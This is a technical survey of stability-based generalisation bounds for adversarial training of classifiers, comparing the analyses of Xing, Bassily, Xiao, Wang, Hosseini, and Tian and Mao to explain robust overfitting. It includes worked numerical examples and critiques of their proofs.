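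With more parameters, θ = 0 is still a single point, but an exact fit occurs everywhere on the surface xᵀθ = y, which is a line when there are two parameters. Each training example has its own surface, so in full-batch gradient descent, crossing one changes the average gradient by only 1/n of the jump in that example's gradient. The jump at θ = 0 does not average out because all the examples share it.

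*Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that with Euclidean perturbations, the adversarial loss of a binary linear classifier is smooth away from θ = 0. The attack always moves the input along the direction of θ, away from its label's side, so the attack's direction doesn't jump as θ changes. But it changes more quickly with θ near zero. If ‖θ‖ stays above m, the smoothness constant is β + εC/m, where C limits how fast the gradient in θ changes with the input. With β = C = 1, ε = 0.5 and m = 0.01, the constant is 51, and the largest step size for which the update is non-expansive falls from 2 to about 0.04.

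Perturbations in the ℓ∞ ball make the gradient jump at many more points. The adversarial loss for regression then contains ‖θ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, in place of ‖θ‖. The attack shifts each input coordinate by ε in a direction that depends on the sign of the matching parameter, so the shift reverses when that parameter crosses zero. With two parameters, the gradient can therefore jump anywhere on the two axes instead of only at the origin. Training will almost never hit the origin exactly, but it can easily cross an axis. For classifiers, *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* proves smoothness under ℓ∞ perturbations only within regions where no parameter is zero or changes sign.

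Xing and colleagues quantify the difference for regression in their appendix. Suppose we add random noise of typical size ξ to d parameters. The chance of landing within ζ of the origin is of order (ζ/ξ)^d, whereas the chance that at least one parameter lands similarly close to zero is of order dζ/ξ. For d = 10 and ζ/ξ = 0.01, these are about 10⁻²⁰ and 0.1, ignoring constants. They conclude that ℓ∞ training is generally the less stable of the two.

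They also looked for abrupt gradient changes in a simulated regression with ten parameters, 1,000 examples and ε = 2. After each step they divided the change in the gradient by the change in the parameters. The ratio averaged 179, and its 99.9th percentile was 323. Much of this may be sampling noise, because successive gradients came from different batches of 100. With a step size of α = 0.01, two unrelated gradients of equal length give a ratio of √2/α ≈ 141 even on a smooth loss. Without a run at ε = 0 for comparison, the experiment cannot separate sampling noise from abrupt changes in the gradient.

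### How a jump drives two runs apart

Two runs of gradient descent on |θ| with step size α = 0.1 start at θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01. The slope is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second, so the runs step to −0.09 and 0.09, and the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18. The adversarial regression loss behaves the same way near its minimum, where runs at 0.99 and 1.01 step to about 1.04 and 0.86.

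On a smooth convex loss, a small enough step size α prevents two runs from moving apart. No step size prevents this on |θ|, because two runs on opposite sides of zero move apart whenever the distance between them is less than α. A smaller α only limits how far apart they get.

With a single parameter, the separation cannot build up. In the example, the next step returns the runs to 0.01 and −0.01. On any convex L-Lipschitz loss, a step on the same training example never leaves the two runs more than 2αL apart unless they already were. With many parameters, however, each jump can push the runs apart in a new direction.

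The proof by Hardt and colleagues that the update is non-expansive fails when the loss is not smooth. In their expansion of the squared distance between the two runs, smoothness ensures that the inner-product term offsets α²‖g − g′‖², where g and g′ are the runs' gradients on the same example. Without smoothness, convexity only guarantees that the inner product is not negative. The gradients have length at most L, so the squared term can be as large as 4α²L², with nothing to offset it. The squared distance may therefore grow by up to 4α²L² at every step, and the distance itself can reach 2αL√T after T steps.

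The gap grows like √T rather than T because convexity rules out pushes that lengthen it directly. At worst, a push is at right angles to the gap and adds to its squared length.

### The bounds of Bassily and colleagues

Bassily and colleagues combine this growth with the steps in which the runs draw different examples. Each such step adds at most 4αL to their bound, and SGD makes an average of T/n of them. For a convex L-Lipschitz loss this gives

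$$\delta \le 2L\alpha\sqrt{T} + \frac{4L\alpha T}{n}$$

The second term is twice the bound for smooth convex losses. The first term is new and is larger than the second until T reaches n²/4, which is 12,500 passes over the data for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

The new term does not contain n, so collecting more data does not reduce it. One pass of SGD takes T = n steps, and with the usual step size of order 1/√n, the new term is of order L for every n. Making both terms shrink requires about n² steps, each much smaller.

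When the step size varies, the sum of the squared step sizes replaces α²T. If L = 1, the bound for the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues is then about 40, which is useless for a loss of ordinary size. The smooth convex bound gave 0.165 for the same step sizes.

For short runs of SGD there is a better bound, because the two runs are identical until they first draw the differing example. Up to constant factors and with L = 1, the orders are:

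| Algorithm | Smooth convex loss | Non-smooth convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | αT/n | min(1, T/n)·α√T + αT/n |
| Full-batch gradient descent | αT/n | α√T + αT/n |

In the earlier worked example (α = 0.01, T = 1,000, n = 50,000), the bound for SGD rises from 0.0004 to about 0.026. For full-batch descent, which uses the differing example from the first step onward, it rises to about 0.63.

A better proof could not remove the √T term. Bassily and colleagues construct a loss and two neighbouring datasets on which the distance really does grow this fast. Ordinary examples have the loss

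$$\max\{0,\ \theta_1-\nu,\ \ldots,\ \theta_D-\nu\}$$

which is zero until some coordinate exceeds a tiny threshold ν. One special example has the loss −(θ₁ + … + θ_D)/K, where K is large. Its slope is very small, and a step on it raises each coordinate by α/K, which is slightly more than ν. The dataset S contains the special example once, and S′ contains only ordinary examples. Both runs start at θ = 0.

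1. On S′, the starting point lies in the flat region, so the parameters never move.
2. On S, nothing happens until SGD draws the special example. That step lifts every coordinate just above ν.
3. All D coordinates now tie for the maximum, and the loss has no gradient there. The algorithm uses a subgradient, which is any slope that keeps a tangent below the convex function. Suppose it uses the slope of one tied coordinate. The step lowers that coordinate by α.
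4. On the next ordinary example, the remaining coordinates still tie, and the algorithm lowers another of them.

After k such steps the run has moved by α in each of k perpendicular directions, so it is about α√k from the other run. For α = 0.01, the distance is 0.32 after 1,000 steps and reaches 1, the radius of the allowed parameter region, after 10,000. The special example only moved the run across the jump, and almost all of the distance comes directly from steps on the examples that both datasets share.

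The construction needs at least min(T, 1/α²) parameters. That is 10,000 for α = 0.01, which is few for a neural network. It also requires the run to start at a specific point and the algorithm to break every tie in a specific way. Bassily and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail from a random starting point, because the run would either miss the region with the jumps or cross it without the distance growing. They tried to fix this by rotating the loss at random, but the resulting lower bound was uninformative, and they left the question open.

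### From non-smooth losses to smooth losses under attack

The upper bound carries over to adversarial training directly, because the adversarial loss inherits convexity and the constant L from the standard loss. Xing and colleagues therefore obtain a bound of order Lα√T + LαT/n for both SGD and full-batch gradient descent, capped by the radius of the parameter region. (An inexact attack adds a further term.)

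The lower bound needs more work, because Bassily and colleagues start from a loss that already has jumps. Xing and colleagues want a standard loss without jumps that acquires them under attack. Their theorem states that for some ε > 0 and some loss that is differentiable and convex in θ, the argument stability of adversarial training is at least of order

$$\min\Big\{1,\frac{T}{n}\Big\}\,\alpha\sqrt{T}+\frac{\alpha T}{n} \ \text{ for SGD}, \qquad \min\Big\{1,\ \alpha\sqrt{T}+\frac{\alpha T}{n}\Big\} \ \text{ for full-batch descent.}$$

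They smooth the corners of the loss used by Bassily and colleagues and make the threshold ν part of the data. Each example has an input x whose coordinates all equal ν, and a marker z that is 1 for the special example and 0 for the others. The loss on ordinary examples is a smoothed version of max{0, θ₁ − x₁, …, θ_D − x_D}. Because the attack radius is below 0.5, the attack can only change x and cannot turn an ordinary example into a special one.

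The runs start as before. On S′ the parameters stay at zero, provided that ε < ν. On S they stay at zero until SGD draws the special example, which lifts every coordinate above ν. Without an attack, a symmetrically rounded maximum would then spread its gradient evenly over the tied coordinates. The attack breaks the tie because it can raise the loss most by using its whole budget on one coordinate of x, which makes the matching term the clear maximum. The gradient then points almost entirely along that coordinate, and the update lowers that coordinate by about α. On the next ordinary example the attack picks another coordinate, so the run follows the same path of perpendicular steps.

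Hardt and colleagues' bound for ordinary training on a smooth convex loss has only the αT/n term. Xing and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training. They propose adding small random noise to the parameters and inputs during training to avoid the jumps in the gradient.

### The non-convex theorem and its advice to take fewer steps

Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound that does not require convexity. It assumes that the parameters and inputs stay within bounded regions and that the step sizes shrink as αₜ ≤ c/t. The standard loss must be L-Lipschitz in θ, and its gradients must change by at most β times any joint change in θ and x. For an exact attack, the argument stability is then at most of order

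$$L\Big(\frac{T}{n}\Big)^{\kappa} \ \text{ for SGD}, \qquad L\,T^{\beta c} \ \text{ for full-batch descent}, \qquad \kappa=\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}$$

The corresponding bound for ordinary SGD is of order T^κ/n. The adversarial bound is larger by a factor of n^(1−κ). When βc = 1, this factor is √n, or about 224 for CIFAR-10.

The factor comes from the steps in which both runs draw the same example. The parameters differ between the two runs, so the attack may return different perturbed inputs for that example. The proof therefore adds a fixed 2αL to the bound on the distance between the runs at every step, on top of the growth that smoothness allows. In ordinary training, such a term is needed only when the runs draw different examples, which happens with probability 1/n.

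Xing and colleagues conclude that adversarial training should use fewer steps than ordinary training, with T much smaller than n. They connect this to Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping helps. Both results favour shorter training, but they differ greatly on how long it should be. With one example per step, T < n means less than a single pass over the data, whereas robust test accuracy in Rice and colleagues' main run peaked after about 100 passes.

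The SGD bound is also weak, because a simple argument gives a better one. The two runs are identical unless SGD draws the differing example, which happens within T steps with probability at most T/n. Even then, they are at most 2r apart, where r is the radius of the parameter region. So δ ≤ 2rT/n for any loss or attack. Since κ is below 1, (T/n)^κ is larger than T/n when T < n and exceeds 1 when T > n. Up to constants, the theorem therefore never improves on the bound that follows from assuming bounded parameters. For βc = 1, n = 50,000 and T = 1,000, with every constant set to 1, the theorem gives 0.14 and the simple argument gives 0.02. The bound for ordinary training gives 0.0006, which is well below 0.02, so it does contain information about SGD.

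The theorem therefore gives no separate reason to stop early. The evidence for early stopping is experimental, and the convex bounds, which also grow with T, match it better.

### Does the instability affect typical training?

The lower bound holds for some loss and some ε. It does not show that adversarial training is unstable for logistic regression, for a neural network, or at the radii people use. Its proof follows that of Bassily and colleagues, so the bound also depends on an exact starting point.

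The two theorems together also do not prove that ordinary training is stable in the constructed example. The gradient of the rounded loss has to change from 0 to about 1 within a distance of roughly √D·α/K, so its smoothness constant β is at least about K/(α√D). Hardt and colleagues' guarantee needs α ≤ 2/β, which would require K to be at most about 2√D, but the proof takes K much larger than √D so that the special example contributes almost nothing. The standard loss is differentiable, as the theorem states, but it is too sharply curved for the guarantee to cover ordinary training at the same step size. Ordinary training may still be stable on this loss.

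Xing and colleagues can reply that uniform stability is a worst-case notion, so a worst-case example is the right test of an upper bound. The lower bound shows that convexity and the Lipschitz property alone cannot guarantee better stability, so any stronger claim about adversarial training needs a further assumption. Xing and colleagues can also point out that the gradient has jumps even in linear regression, for every ε > 0, and that one of these jumps can lie exactly at the minimum.

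A large δ does not by itself imply a large generalisation gap, but later work on non-smooth losses helps the case made by Xing and colleagues. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) shows that, with α of order 1/√n, one pass of SGD gives the best possible rate, but a second pass can leave a population loss that does not shrink as n grows. From the second pass onwards, the worst-case population loss is of order 1/(αT) + α√T, so the extra term in the stability bound also appears in the population loss. The paper also finds a sharp separation between smooth and non-smooth losses, as their argument requires.

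This result also concerns the worst case, and the link between instability and generalisation error is less clear for full-batch descent. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) studies gradient descent with rounded parameters, where rounding has an effect similar to a gradient jump, and finds that the instability is clearly larger than the generalisation error. According to the paper, nobody has established whether this also holds for ordinary full-batch descent on non-smooth convex losses, because tight bounds on its generalisation error are missing.

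Gradient jumps are also common outside adversarial training. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the gradient of their standard loss also jumps. Xing and colleagues removed this source of non-smoothness in their network experiments by replacing the ReLU gradient with a smooth one. Yet ordinary training with ReLU networks seldom leads to a long decline in test accuracy, so the mere presence of jumps cannot explain robust overfitting. For jumps to be the cause, attacks would have to make them larger or more frequent, or place them where training ends up, and the bounds measure none of these effects. Tian and Mao instead look for the cause in the sign function that PGD uses.

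The √T term explains the timing of robust overfitting no better than the smooth convex bound did. In the main run of Rice and colleagues, more than 99% of the sum of squared step sizes accumulates before the first drop in α, and robust test accuracy starts to fall only after that drop. The account of where jumps come from explains the timing better, because jumps should become more frequent late in training as the model fits more examples closely.

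The biggest mismatch with experiments is that the bound hardly depends on the radius ε, whereas in experiments robust overfitting is mild at small radii. The radius enters the bound only through L, so the √T term remains as ε goes to zero, even though adversarial training becomes ordinary training. The lower bound has the same problem in a more extreme form. Its proof requires ε < ν < α/K, and with α = 0.01, T = 1,000 and n = 50,000, K must be well above 50,000. This makes the radius smaller than 0.0000002, yet the theorem still gives the full √T term.

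Xing and colleagues can answer this objection well, because the missing dependence on the perturbation radius ε follows from their own reasoning. The jumps in the regression example have size 4ε, so they vanish as ε goes to zero. In the non-convex proof, the fixed separation of 2αL covers the difference between the gradients at the perturbed and original inputs. Under the theorem's assumptions, this difference is at most βε, since the attack moves the input by at most ε. Replacing L with βε would make the extra term proportional to ε. Xiao and colleagues derive bounds of this kind, in which the damage after many steps grows at a rate between ε√T and εT.

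## The view that instability grows with the size of the perturbation

Xiao and colleagues (2022) also argue that gradient jumps destabilise training, but they relate the size of a jump to the perturbation radius ε. Their bound therefore grows with ε, and at ε = 0 it becomes Hardt and colleagues' bound for ordinary training.

### How large a gradient jump can be

The proof assumes that the standard loss ℓ is L-Lipschitz in θ, and that its gradient with respect to θ is β-Lipschitz in θ and L_z-Lipschitz in the input.

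Take two parameter vectors θ₁ and θ₂ and one example (x, y). Let x₁ be the worst input in the ball for θ₁, and x₂ the worst input for θ₂. The gradient of the adversarial loss h at θ₁ is the gradient of ℓ at θ₁ and x₁, and similarly for θ₂. Adding and subtracting the gradient at θ₂ and x₁ gives

$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1)-\nabla h(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla \ell(\theta_1;x_1,y)-\nabla \ell(\theta_2;x_1,y)\| + \|\nabla \ell(\theta_2;x_1,y)-\nabla \ell(\theta_2;x_2,y)\|$$

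In the first term only the parameters change, so it is at most β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. In the second only the input changes. Both x₁ and x₂ lie within ε of x, so they are at most 2ε apart, and the term is at most 2L_zε. Therefore

$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1)-\nabla h(\theta_2)\| \le \beta\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + \eta, \qquad \eta = 2L_z\varepsilon$$

Xiao and colleagues call this property approximate smoothness and credit the lemma to earlier work on the loss landscape of adversarial training. The constant η limits how much the gradient can change between two nearly identical points.

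The limit can be exact, as in the one-parameter regression example from the previous section. There, ε was 0.5, and the slope of h jumped from −3 to −1 at θ = 0. The gradient of the standard loss at θ = 0 is −2x, so L_z is 2 at that point and η = 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, the size of the jump.

When η = 0, approximate smoothness is ordinary smoothness. Every L-Lipschitz loss is approximately smooth with η = 2L, because two gradients of length at most L differ by at most 2L. The lemma therefore adds information only when L_zε is smaller than L.

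L_z also depends on the norm that defines the ball. An ℓ∞ attack can change all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. A loss with L_z = 1 for Euclidean distance can have an L_z of up to 55 for ℓ∞ distance. The worked examples below set L_z = 1 with ε = 8/255, so their η may be much smaller than that of a real image classifier.

If ℓ were strongly concave in the input, h would have no jumps and η would disappear, but β would be larger. Xiao and colleagues cover this case in an appendix but give it little weight, because the losses people train on are not strongly concave in the input.

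### From the jump to a stability bound

Approximate smoothness improves the stability bound, but according to Xiao and colleagues, optimisation theorists rarely use it because it does not improve SGD's convergence rate over that for a general non-smooth loss.

Consider again two runs that draw the same example, with gradients g and g′ at θ and θ′. For a smooth convex loss, the inner product of g − g′ with θ − θ′ was at least ‖g − g′‖²/β, and this kept the runs from moving apart. For an approximately smooth convex loss, Xiao and colleagues prove the weaker inequality

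$$\langle g-g',\,\theta-\theta'\rangle \ge \frac{1}{\beta}\big[\|g-g'\|-\eta\big]_+^2$$

where [·]₊ replaces a negative number with zero. Only the part of the gradient difference beyond η helps to hold the runs together. If the gradients differ by at most η, one step can obviously add no more than αη to the distance between the runs. If they differ by more, the inner product offsets enough of the excess that the same limit holds, provided that α ≤ 1/β.

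The rest of the proof follows Hardt and colleagues. With probability 1 − 1/n the runs draw the same example and the distance dₜ grows by at most αₜη. With probability 1/n they draw the differing one, and it grows by at most 2αₜL. So

$$\mathbb{E}\,d_{t+1} \le \mathbb{E}\,d_t + \alpha_t\Big(\eta+\frac{2L}{n}\Big), \qquad \rho \le L\Big(\eta+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

With L = L_z = 1, ε = 8/255 and n = 50,000, η is 0.063 and 2L/n is 0.00004, so η is about 1,570 times as large. After 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the bound is 0.63, compared with 0.0004 for ordinary training. Nearly all of the 0.63 comes from steps on examples that the two datasets share. The two terms are equal only at ε = 0.00002, about 1/200 of one colour level, so η dominates the bound at any radius that people use.

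*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, also uses the definition in a stability analysis. Its update lemma adds η per step where Xiao and colleagues add αη, so the added term is a hundred times looser at α = 0.01.

### Whether the extra term grows like T or √T

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some convex, L-Lipschitz and approximately smooth loss, and for some pair of neighbouring datasets, the argument stability is at least of order

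$$\eta\alpha\sqrt{T}+\frac{L\alpha T}{n}$$

They reuse the construction of Bassily and colleagues, in which the run on one dataset takes a series of perpendicular steps while the other run stays still. They change only the loss on ordinary examples, multiplying it by η. Each step then has length αη instead of α, so T perpendicular steps cover a total distance of αη√T from the starting point.

This is weaker evidence about adversarial training than the matching form of the two bounds suggests. Xing and colleagues derived their loss from a smooth standard loss under an attack of radius ε, but this proof does not. It also analyses full-batch steps, although the theorem is about SGD. With one example per step, the two runs stay identical until SGD draws the differing example, so the first term can only appear in full after about n steps.

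The upper bound grows like ηαT and the lower bound like ηα√T. For convex losses, a more careful use of Xiao and colleagues' own inequality closes this gap. Write u for ‖g − g′‖. When α ≤ 1/β, inserting the inequality into the squared distance after one step gives

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|^2 \le \|\theta-\theta'\|^2 - 2\alpha^2[u-\eta]_+^2 + \alpha^2u^2$$

The last two terms together are largest at u = 2η, where they come to 2α²η². A step on a shared example therefore adds at most 2α²η² to the *squared* distance, and after T steps

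$$\delta \le \sqrt{2}\,\eta\alpha\sqrt{T}+\frac{2L\alpha T}{n}$$

The original proof loses this because it allows each jump to push the runs directly apart, which convexity rules out.

The difference is large for long runs. In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, the step sizes sum to about 4,100. With L = L_z = 1, the linear bound is about 257 and the √T version about 1.9. Both are too large to be useful guarantees for a loss of ordinary size, though the second is close to the range of values such losses take. Networks do not have convex losses, and for them the gap between √T and T remains open.

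### Strongly convex and non-convex losses

If h is strongly convex with constant λ, each step also shrinks the existing distance by a factor of 1 − αλ. The recursion then has a limit that does not depend on T:

$$\rho \le \frac{L\eta}{\lambda}+\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}$$

Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting would disappear with a strongly convex loss, but that adversarial training would still do worse than ordinary training by an amount of order η.

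The second half of that conclusion does not follow. Bousquet and Elisseeff's argument shows that exact minimisers of a strongly convex objective are at most 2L/(λn) apart, even if the gradient of the loss has jumps. If SGD uses small enough steps for long enough, both runs end near their minimisers, and the term Lη/λ, which comes from how the proof counts jumps along the way, greatly overstates the distance between the runs.

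Without convexity, a shared example can multiply the distance by 1 + αβ and then add αη. Xiao and colleagues take shrinking steps αₜ ≤ c/t and a loss between 0 and 1, and split the analysis at the first draw of the differing example, as Hardt and colleagues did. For runs that are not too long, this gives

$$\rho \le \frac{2}{n-1}\,T^{\kappa}\Big(\frac{2L^2+L\eta n}{\beta}\Big)^{1-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa=\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}$$

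For longer runs they give a simpler bound, which grows like ηT when βc = 1.

With all constants set to 1, n = 50,000 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.071 for ε = 8/255 and 0.0018 for ε = 0. For a loss between 0 and 1, the simple argument already used against Xing and colleagues' non-convex theorem gives ρ ≤ T/n, which is 0.02 here. At ε = 8/255, the theorem's bound is smaller than T/n only after about a quarter of a pass over the data, and it exceeds 1 after about four passes, whereas adversarial training usually runs for a hundred or more.

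Xiao and colleagues say that convexity makes no major difference in their analysis, and they draw most of their conclusions from the convex case. But in the non-convex case, their optimisation theorem bounds only the size of the gradient, and it assumes a constant step size, whereas their stability theorem assumes shrinking ones. They add the two bounds to show that a term of order ηT remains, but the sum does not bound the excess risk of any single algorithm. They acknowledge that inferring a small risk from a small gradient would require a further condition on the loss.

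### The best time to stop

For convex losses with a fixed step size, Xiao and colleagues add the optimisation error to the generalisation gap. If D is the distance from the starting point to the optimum, the excess risk is at most

$$L\eta\alpha T + \frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n} + \frac{D^2}{\alpha T} + L^2\alpha$$

The first term is the only one that ordinary training lacks. Early in training the third term dominates, and more steps help. Later the first term takes over, and more steps make the bound worse. Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation of robust overfitting. The sum is smallest at

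$$T^* = \frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta+2L^2/n}}$$

where it equals 2D√(Lη + 2L²/n) + L²α. For L = L_z = D = 1, n = 50,000 and α = 0.01, this gives:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| η | 0 | 0.063 |
| Best number of steps T* | about 15,800 | about 400 |
| Bound on excess risk at T* | 0.023 | 0.51 |

An untrained model has an excess risk of at most LD = 1 here, so the guarantee for adversarial training is only about twice as good as the guarantee without training. Once η dominates, T* is proportional to 1/√ε, so halving the radius allows about 40% more steps. More data would hardly change T*, which would still be about 400 with infinitely many examples.

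The factor of 40 between the two stopping times is mostly an artefact of the proof. After 400 steps of SGD with one example per step, more than 99% of pairs of runs have not yet drawn the differing example, so their models are identical, but the bound has added αη at every step. Replacing the linear term with the √T version raises the best T to about 3,600. If the extra term also starts only when SGD first draws the differing example, the best T is about 7,500. Under this analysis, adversarial training should still stop earlier than ordinary training, but by a factor of roughly 2 instead of 40.

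Nobody knows D, L or L_z for a real network, so the formula cannot be used to calculate the epoch at which to stop training. Xiao and colleagues recommend using a validation set, which is how Rice and colleagues chose their stopping point. They also apply the bound to weight averaging and cyclic learning rates, and find that it supports using both. For future work they suggest lowering L_z, for example with smoother activation functions or a penalty on its local size.

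### Experiments with different radii

Xiao and colleagues found that robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, as the bound predicts. They kept α fixed to match the theory, and trained a PreActResNet-18 with ℓ∞ PGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with ε set to 2/255, 4/255, 6/255, 8/255 and 10/255. During the decline, the generalisation error was also larger than the training error, which fits the bound, whose first term dominates late in training.

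Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, found a similar pattern when they trained ResNet-18 networks on the same three datasets and on Tiny-ImageNet, with ε between 0 and 8/255. The robust generalisation gap increased with ε and was already large at 2/255. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the gap grew steadily throughout training, while robust test accuracy rose for the first 100 epochs and started to fall when the learning rate dropped. A stability bound describes the growth of the gap, but the turning point in test accuracy also depends on how fast the training loss is falling.

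The theory only loosely matches how the decline depends on T. Xiao and colleagues report that the decline was close to linear in T at ε = 2/255 and closer to √T at large radii, in line with their upper and lower bounds. They judged this from the curves without fitting an exponent, and they report no error bars. Both bounds are proportional to ε at every radius, so neither implies that the shape of the curve should change with ε. They list this as an open question. A curve can also flatten because accuracy has less room to fall, and the theorems concern the gap in loss, not test accuracy.

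The sweep ends at 10/255, just beyond the radius at which the trend reversed in Wei and colleagues' experiments. They measured smaller declines at 12/255 and 16/255, which a term proportional to ε does not explain by itself. It could explain them if the networks also fit their training data less well at large radii.

Xiao and colleagues trained a published ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 50 more epochs and again saw robust overfitting. This was one run, so it shows that robust overfitting occurs on a large dataset but does not test how it depends on ε.

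None of these experiments measured the quantities in the theorem. A direct test would be to repeat Hardt and colleagues' experiment on pairs of networks, using adversarial training at several radii, and check whether the distance between the networks grows in proportion to ε. Accuracy curves are not enough to determine this, because a larger ε also makes the learning problem harder.

### Bounds that depend on the data

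The bound of Xiao and colleagues is the same for every data distribution, since uniform stability takes the worst case over all datasets. Wang and colleagues replace it with on-average stability, a notion from earlier work on ordinary learning:

$$\sup_{i}\ \mathbb{E}_{S,z,A}\big[h(A(S);z)-h(A(S^{(i)});z)\big]$$

Here S is a random training set drawn from the distribution D, z is a fresh example from D, and S⁽ⁱ⁾ is S with its i-th example replaced by z. The supremum is now only over the position i. This average appeared in the swap proof before its last step, so it still bounds the expected gap but loses much less information.

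Their convex theorem covers a single pass of SGD over shuffled data. Let σ² bound the variance of the stochastic gradients, and let Δ be the excess risk of the starting point. With a constant step size α ≤ 1/β, the gap is at most

$$\eta\alpha LT+\frac{2\alpha LT}{n}\big(\sigma+\sqrt{2}\,\sigma+2\sqrt{\eta L}\big)+\frac{4L\sqrt{\alpha\Delta T}}{n}$$

For ordinary training, this can be an improvement. If η is zero and σ is negligible, only the last term remains, and it grows like √T instead of T. A starting point with a small Δ then directly reduces the bound.

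The improvement does little for adversarial training because it leaves the first term unchanged. That term was already in Xiao and colleagues' bound and does not depend on the data. In the worked example with T = 1,000 and σ = Δ = 1, it is 0.63, while the two data-dependent terms add up to about 0.001.

In the non-convex theorem, the data do affect the main term. The bound is

$$\frac{1+\frac{1}{c\gamma}}{n}\,\big(2cL^2+nc\eta L\big)^{\frac{1}{1+c\gamma}}\,\big(\bar R\,T\big)^{\frac{c\gamma}{1+c\gamma}}$$

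where R̄ is the expected population risk of the trained model. It takes the place of the largest possible loss in Xiao and colleagues' version. The constant γ takes the place of β, and is small if the loss has little curvature at the starting point. A version for several passes keeps R̄ but goes back to β.

Wang and colleagues state that after one pass this bound shrinks like n to the power −1/(1 + cγ). This is right for ordinary training, but for a fixed η above zero, the bracket grows with n. With T = n the powers of n cancel, so the bound stays constant.

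The non-convex theorem also relies on the questionable assumption that h has a second derivative which changes only gradually, apart from a constant. A loss with a second derivative everywhere has no gradient jumps, but η was introduced because of those jumps. The proof also takes the second derivative of h to be that of ℓ at the worst input, which ignores how the worst input moves as θ changes.

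The main application is to data poisoning, in which someone makes small changes to the training images so that models learn badly from them. Some poisons target adversarial training and aim to leave the model without robustness on clean data. Poisoning alters σ, Δ, the initial curvature and R̄, so it can change the bound of Wang and colleagues, but not a bound that ignores the data distribution.

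Wang and colleagues tested this by poisoning both the training and the test images of CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, and training against attacks of radius 4/255. Three of the five poisons clearly shrank the robust generalisation gap on the poisoned data. On CIFAR-100, a stronger version of one of them gave a smaller gap and lower robust test accuracy. They attribute the smaller gap to the poisons adding easily learned patterns that recur in the poisoned test images, which lowers R̄. A small gap therefore doesn't show that training went well, because a model can generalise to poisoned images and still have little robustness on clean ones.

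### Networks of cooperating learners

*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extends the convex bound to learners that exchange only parameters, not data. Each of K learners holds N examples. At every iteration, each learner takes an adversarial gradient step on one of its examples, then replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.

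Replacing one of the KN examples directly affects a single learner, and only when that learner draws it. The averaging step spreads the disturbance over the network without increasing its total size. Every gradient step still adds up to 2αL_zε for each learner, and averaging does not remove this. The expected gap for any learner is at most

$$2L\Big(L_z\varepsilon+\frac{L}{KN}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

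which is the bound of Xiao and colleagues with n = KN. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that cooperation improves generalisation. With L = L_z = 1, ε = 8/255 and ten examples per learner, going from one learner to ten lowers the bracket from 0.131 to 0.041. No number of further learners can bring it below 0.031.

They tested the prediction on logistic regression, where the loss is convex as the theorem requires. Ten learners each had ten examples with 200 features, and 10% of the labels were wrong. Over 15 trials, the robust generalisation gap grew with both ε and T. Fully connected learners had smaller gaps than isolated ones, although the bound is the same for every network. (It holds even for isolated learners because it compares the population risk with the average risk on everyone's examples, most of which an isolated learner never saw.)

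The experiment supports the predicted trend more than the proposed mechanism. Hosseini and colleagues used Euclidean perturbations, for which the gradient of a linear classifier's adversarial loss rarely jumps during training, yet the generalisation gap still grew with ε. A larger perturbation also makes the loss steeper and more curved, and either change could widen the gap.

### The term that more data cannot reduce

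The main objection to this account is that η does not depend on n. For a fixed radius and a fixed sum of step sizes, the bound of Xiao and colleagues tends to LηΣαₜ as the training set grows, so it cannot be used to show that enough data closes the gap. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues answered that this matches what happens in practice, because robust test error rises late in training on all the common datasets. They split the error into a part of order T^κ·ε and a part of order T^κ/n. They identify the first with robust overfitting and say that a better algorithm can reduce it, while only more data can reduce the second. To support the claim about the second part, they cite robustness gains that others obtained from extra images with machine-made labels and from generated images.

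This answer treats an upper bound as if it were the actual error. For convex losses, at least, more data can reduce the error further than the bound from Xiao and colleagues guarantees. The classical analysis of single-pass SGD does not require a smooth loss, so it also covers the adversarial loss, and it bounds the excess risk by DL/√n. In the worked example this bound is 0.0045, compared with 0.51 from the stopping-time formula. Xiao and colleagues can fairly reply that people train for many passes, and that robust overfitting appears only then. But robust overfitting on 50,000 images is equally compatible with a term that never shrinks as n grows and with one that shrinks slowly, so distinguishing them requires experiments that vary n.

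## The view that the attack used in training sets the instability

The extra term in the bound of Xiao and colleagues depends on the attack only through its radius ε, the furthest it can move an input. The term is therefore the same for ten steps of PGD as for random perturbations of the same radius. Tian and Mao object that attacks with the same radius led to very different generalisation gaps in their experiments. Their own bounds depend on how far the perturbed input moves when the parameters change a little. They attribute robust overfitting largely to the sign function in PGD, which can turn a tiny change in the parameters into a large change in the perturbed input.

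### Separate attacks for training and evaluation

Tian and Mao use two attack maps. The map π perturbs the inputs during training, and the map J perturbs them when someone measures the loss, on training and test examples alike. The measured loss is

$$\ell_J(\theta;x,y)=\ell\big(\theta;\,J(x;y,\theta),\,y\big)$$

This is the standard loss if J does not change the input, and h if J always finds the worst input. Rice and colleagues used the same PGD attack in training and testing, so π = J in their experiments. The two maps differ when, for example, a model is trained against a weak attack and tested against a stronger one.

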